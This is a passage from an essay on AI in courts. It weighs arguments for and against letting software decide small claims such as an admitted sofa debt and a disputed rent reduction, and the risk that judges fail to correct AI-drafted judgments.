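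These texts determine what a German or Lithuanian court may do today, but they are less useful as an argument about what the law should be, since a parliament can amend a constitution. They also do not cover everything a court issues. Judicial assistants already handle payment orders in Germany and Estonia, and few people regard this as an attack on the judiciary, because the debtor can turn the case into an ordinary lawsuit by objecting.

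The right to a fair trial supports the same conclusion, but less certainly. Article 6 of the European Convention does not explicitly require the members of a tribunal to be human, presumably because nobody in 1950 thought it necessary. *AI in the Courtroom* finds strong support for human judges in a "thicker reading" of the article that includes human dignity. But under Mizaras's living-instrument approach, the same article could over time be read to allow AI judges. Anyone arguing from dignity therefore needs to explain what a person loses when software decides.

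One answer is that a judge can be held responsible for the decision. A judge who decides the case of the cold flat wrongly is an identifiable person who took an oath and can be asked to explain. If a program decides it wrongly, the tenant may be able to complain about the company that built it or the ministry that bought it. But holding the ministry responsible would make the executive answerable for the content of judgments, and a government that answers for judgments will want to influence them. This would especially worry a landlord suing a city council over a lease, because the council is itself a public authority.

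Judges also change the law, sometimes in cases over small sums. Around the turn of the century, companies sued some people in Barcelona who had bought encyclopaedias on instalments. Before the buyers had responded, the judge asked the CJEU whether a court could look into an unfair contract term that no one had challenged. The ruling, *Océano* (2000), is the origin of the rules that now cause problems for Estonia's payment orders. Software could have applied the law of the time correctly without raising that question. Someone could design a program to flag doubtful rules for a judge, but it would have to identify a rule as doubtful even when every earlier decision had treated it as settled.

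Jonathan Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, made a broader argument against AI judges in June 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he accepts that AI can help judges through masses of documents, but argues that judging also depends on impressions and on moral and emotional responses, not only on analytical logic. He says AI cannot empathise with people's "failings and their follies", and predicts that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine.

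A judge's emotions can harm a decision as well as help it. In *Judge AI*, sympathy influenced the judges where the law did not allow it, and a tenant who makes a bad impression may prefer a court that feels no emotion. Sumption's argument works better for decisions in which the law requires an assessment of people, such as whether the landlord behaved reasonably after learning that the heating had failed.

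Researchers can test the prediction about acceptance. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants found the human proceedings fairer, as Sumption would expect, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could understand. Their preference for humans seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that only a human could listen.

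Those doubts may fade as people get used to capable models, so public acceptance is an uncertain basis for a permanent rule. But the participants were judging cases on paper. Someone who has just lost €800 to a landlord after describing their cold home to a machine may feel differently, and an experiment of this kind cannot reproduce that experience.

Being heard by a judge may matter in a way that opinion surveys miss, because the judge is obliged to face the tenant, listen, and then take responsibility for the answer. The tenant can also see when a point has not got across and put it another way. A chatbot can ask follow-up questions too, perhaps more patiently than a busy judge, but it cannot take on the judge's obligation. People who think this obligation is part of justice will want a human judge even if the software is more accurate, while those who see courts mainly as a way to settle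 disputes will not. Experiments cannot resolve this disagreement about what courts are for.

### Why rejecting AI judges does not settle the case for AI assistants

Many opponents of AI judges conclude that AI should only assist human judges, but that conclusion needs a separate argument. Paar (2026) holds that AI's failings as a judge are differences of kind rather than degree, which improvement will not remove. If that is right, an AI-drafted judgment has the same defect whether software issues it or a judge signs it. The judge is supposed to correct the defect, but much of the research on people who supervise machines suggests that judges would often not notice it.

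Some critics of decision support go further than Green and argue that assisting judges with software can be worse than openly delegating decisions to it. To let software decide small claims, a parliament would have to pass a law and would probably demand proof that the software worked. If a tool only helps the judge, the software may end up making the decision anyway, without that law or proof. On this view, "a human in the loop" is appealing partly because it looks like a sensible compromise between using AI fully and not using it at all.

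The critics propose assigning each task to either the judge or the software, instead of having them share it. Software would handle tasks that do not need a judge, such as transcribing a hearing or filling in the date and address on a finished judgment. Where the contributions of judge and machine are hard to separate, as in a draft with reasons, they argue that the law should decide openly which of them does the task, which might mean banning software from it.

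This is a serious objection to the European approach, which considers AI assistance acceptable because the judge has the final say. It overstates how often human review fails, since the students in Los Angeles corrected most of their program's errors. But they could look up the answers in the file. A judge has nothing to check a proposed rent reduction against, so the objection is much stronger in that case.

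It also does not justify AI judges, because someone who accepts that a judge often fails to correct a draft can respond by giving up the draft. But it does mean that courts cannot reject a robot judge as unfit to decide and then adopt its drafts without showing that judges correct them.

### An unpaid sofa and a cold flat

The two disputes show that the kind of claim matters a great deal. Suppose the customer admits owing €600 for the sofa and the shop has dropped its late fee. In the other dispute, the tenant says the flat was cold for four months, but the landlord says the problem was fixed after two.

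| Argument | Admitted debt for the sofa | Disputed rent for the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Courts are slow and expensive | Applies, though payment orders are already quick | Applies with full force |
| Judges are inconsistent | Hardly applies, as only one sum is right | Applies |
| An appeal keeps control with a judge | Convincing if objecting is free and simple | Weak, because the appeal must repeat the work or skip the facts |
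| Constitutions reserve judging to judges | Weak, as other officials already issue such orders | Applies |
| Somebody must answer for the decision | Applies | Applies |
| Judges can change the law | Hardly applies once the fee is gone | Applies |
| The parties should be heard by a person | Weak, since they agree | Applies with full force |

Only the arguments about delay and responsibility matter much in both cases. In the sofa case, responsibility is easy to arrange because a named official can answer for the system and correct an order sent to the wrong address. The reasons for requiring a judge in particular, such as hearing the parties and developing the law, apply almost entirely to the flat case. So does the complaint that judges are inconsistent, which is a good reason to give them better guidance on rent reductions but not to let software choose the percentage.

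A court could reasonably let software issue the order for €600 without asking a judge to sign it. A judge's decision would add little, since the customer has in effect decided the case by admitting the debt. In the rent case, letting software issue the order would leave it to decide everything that makes the dispute a matter for a court.

Most small debts fall between these examples because the debtor does not respond. Silence can mean that the customer agrees, has moved house, or is afraid to open the envelope. If the shop still claims its €150 fee, silence also means that nobody raises the one question a judge might have decided in the customer's favour. An automated procedure for silent debtors would therefore need to send doubtful fees to a judge before issuing the order, or make objecting so easy that silence becomes fair evidence of consent. Somebody would also have to decide whether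 a reply such as "I'll pay when you fix the leg" counts as an objection.
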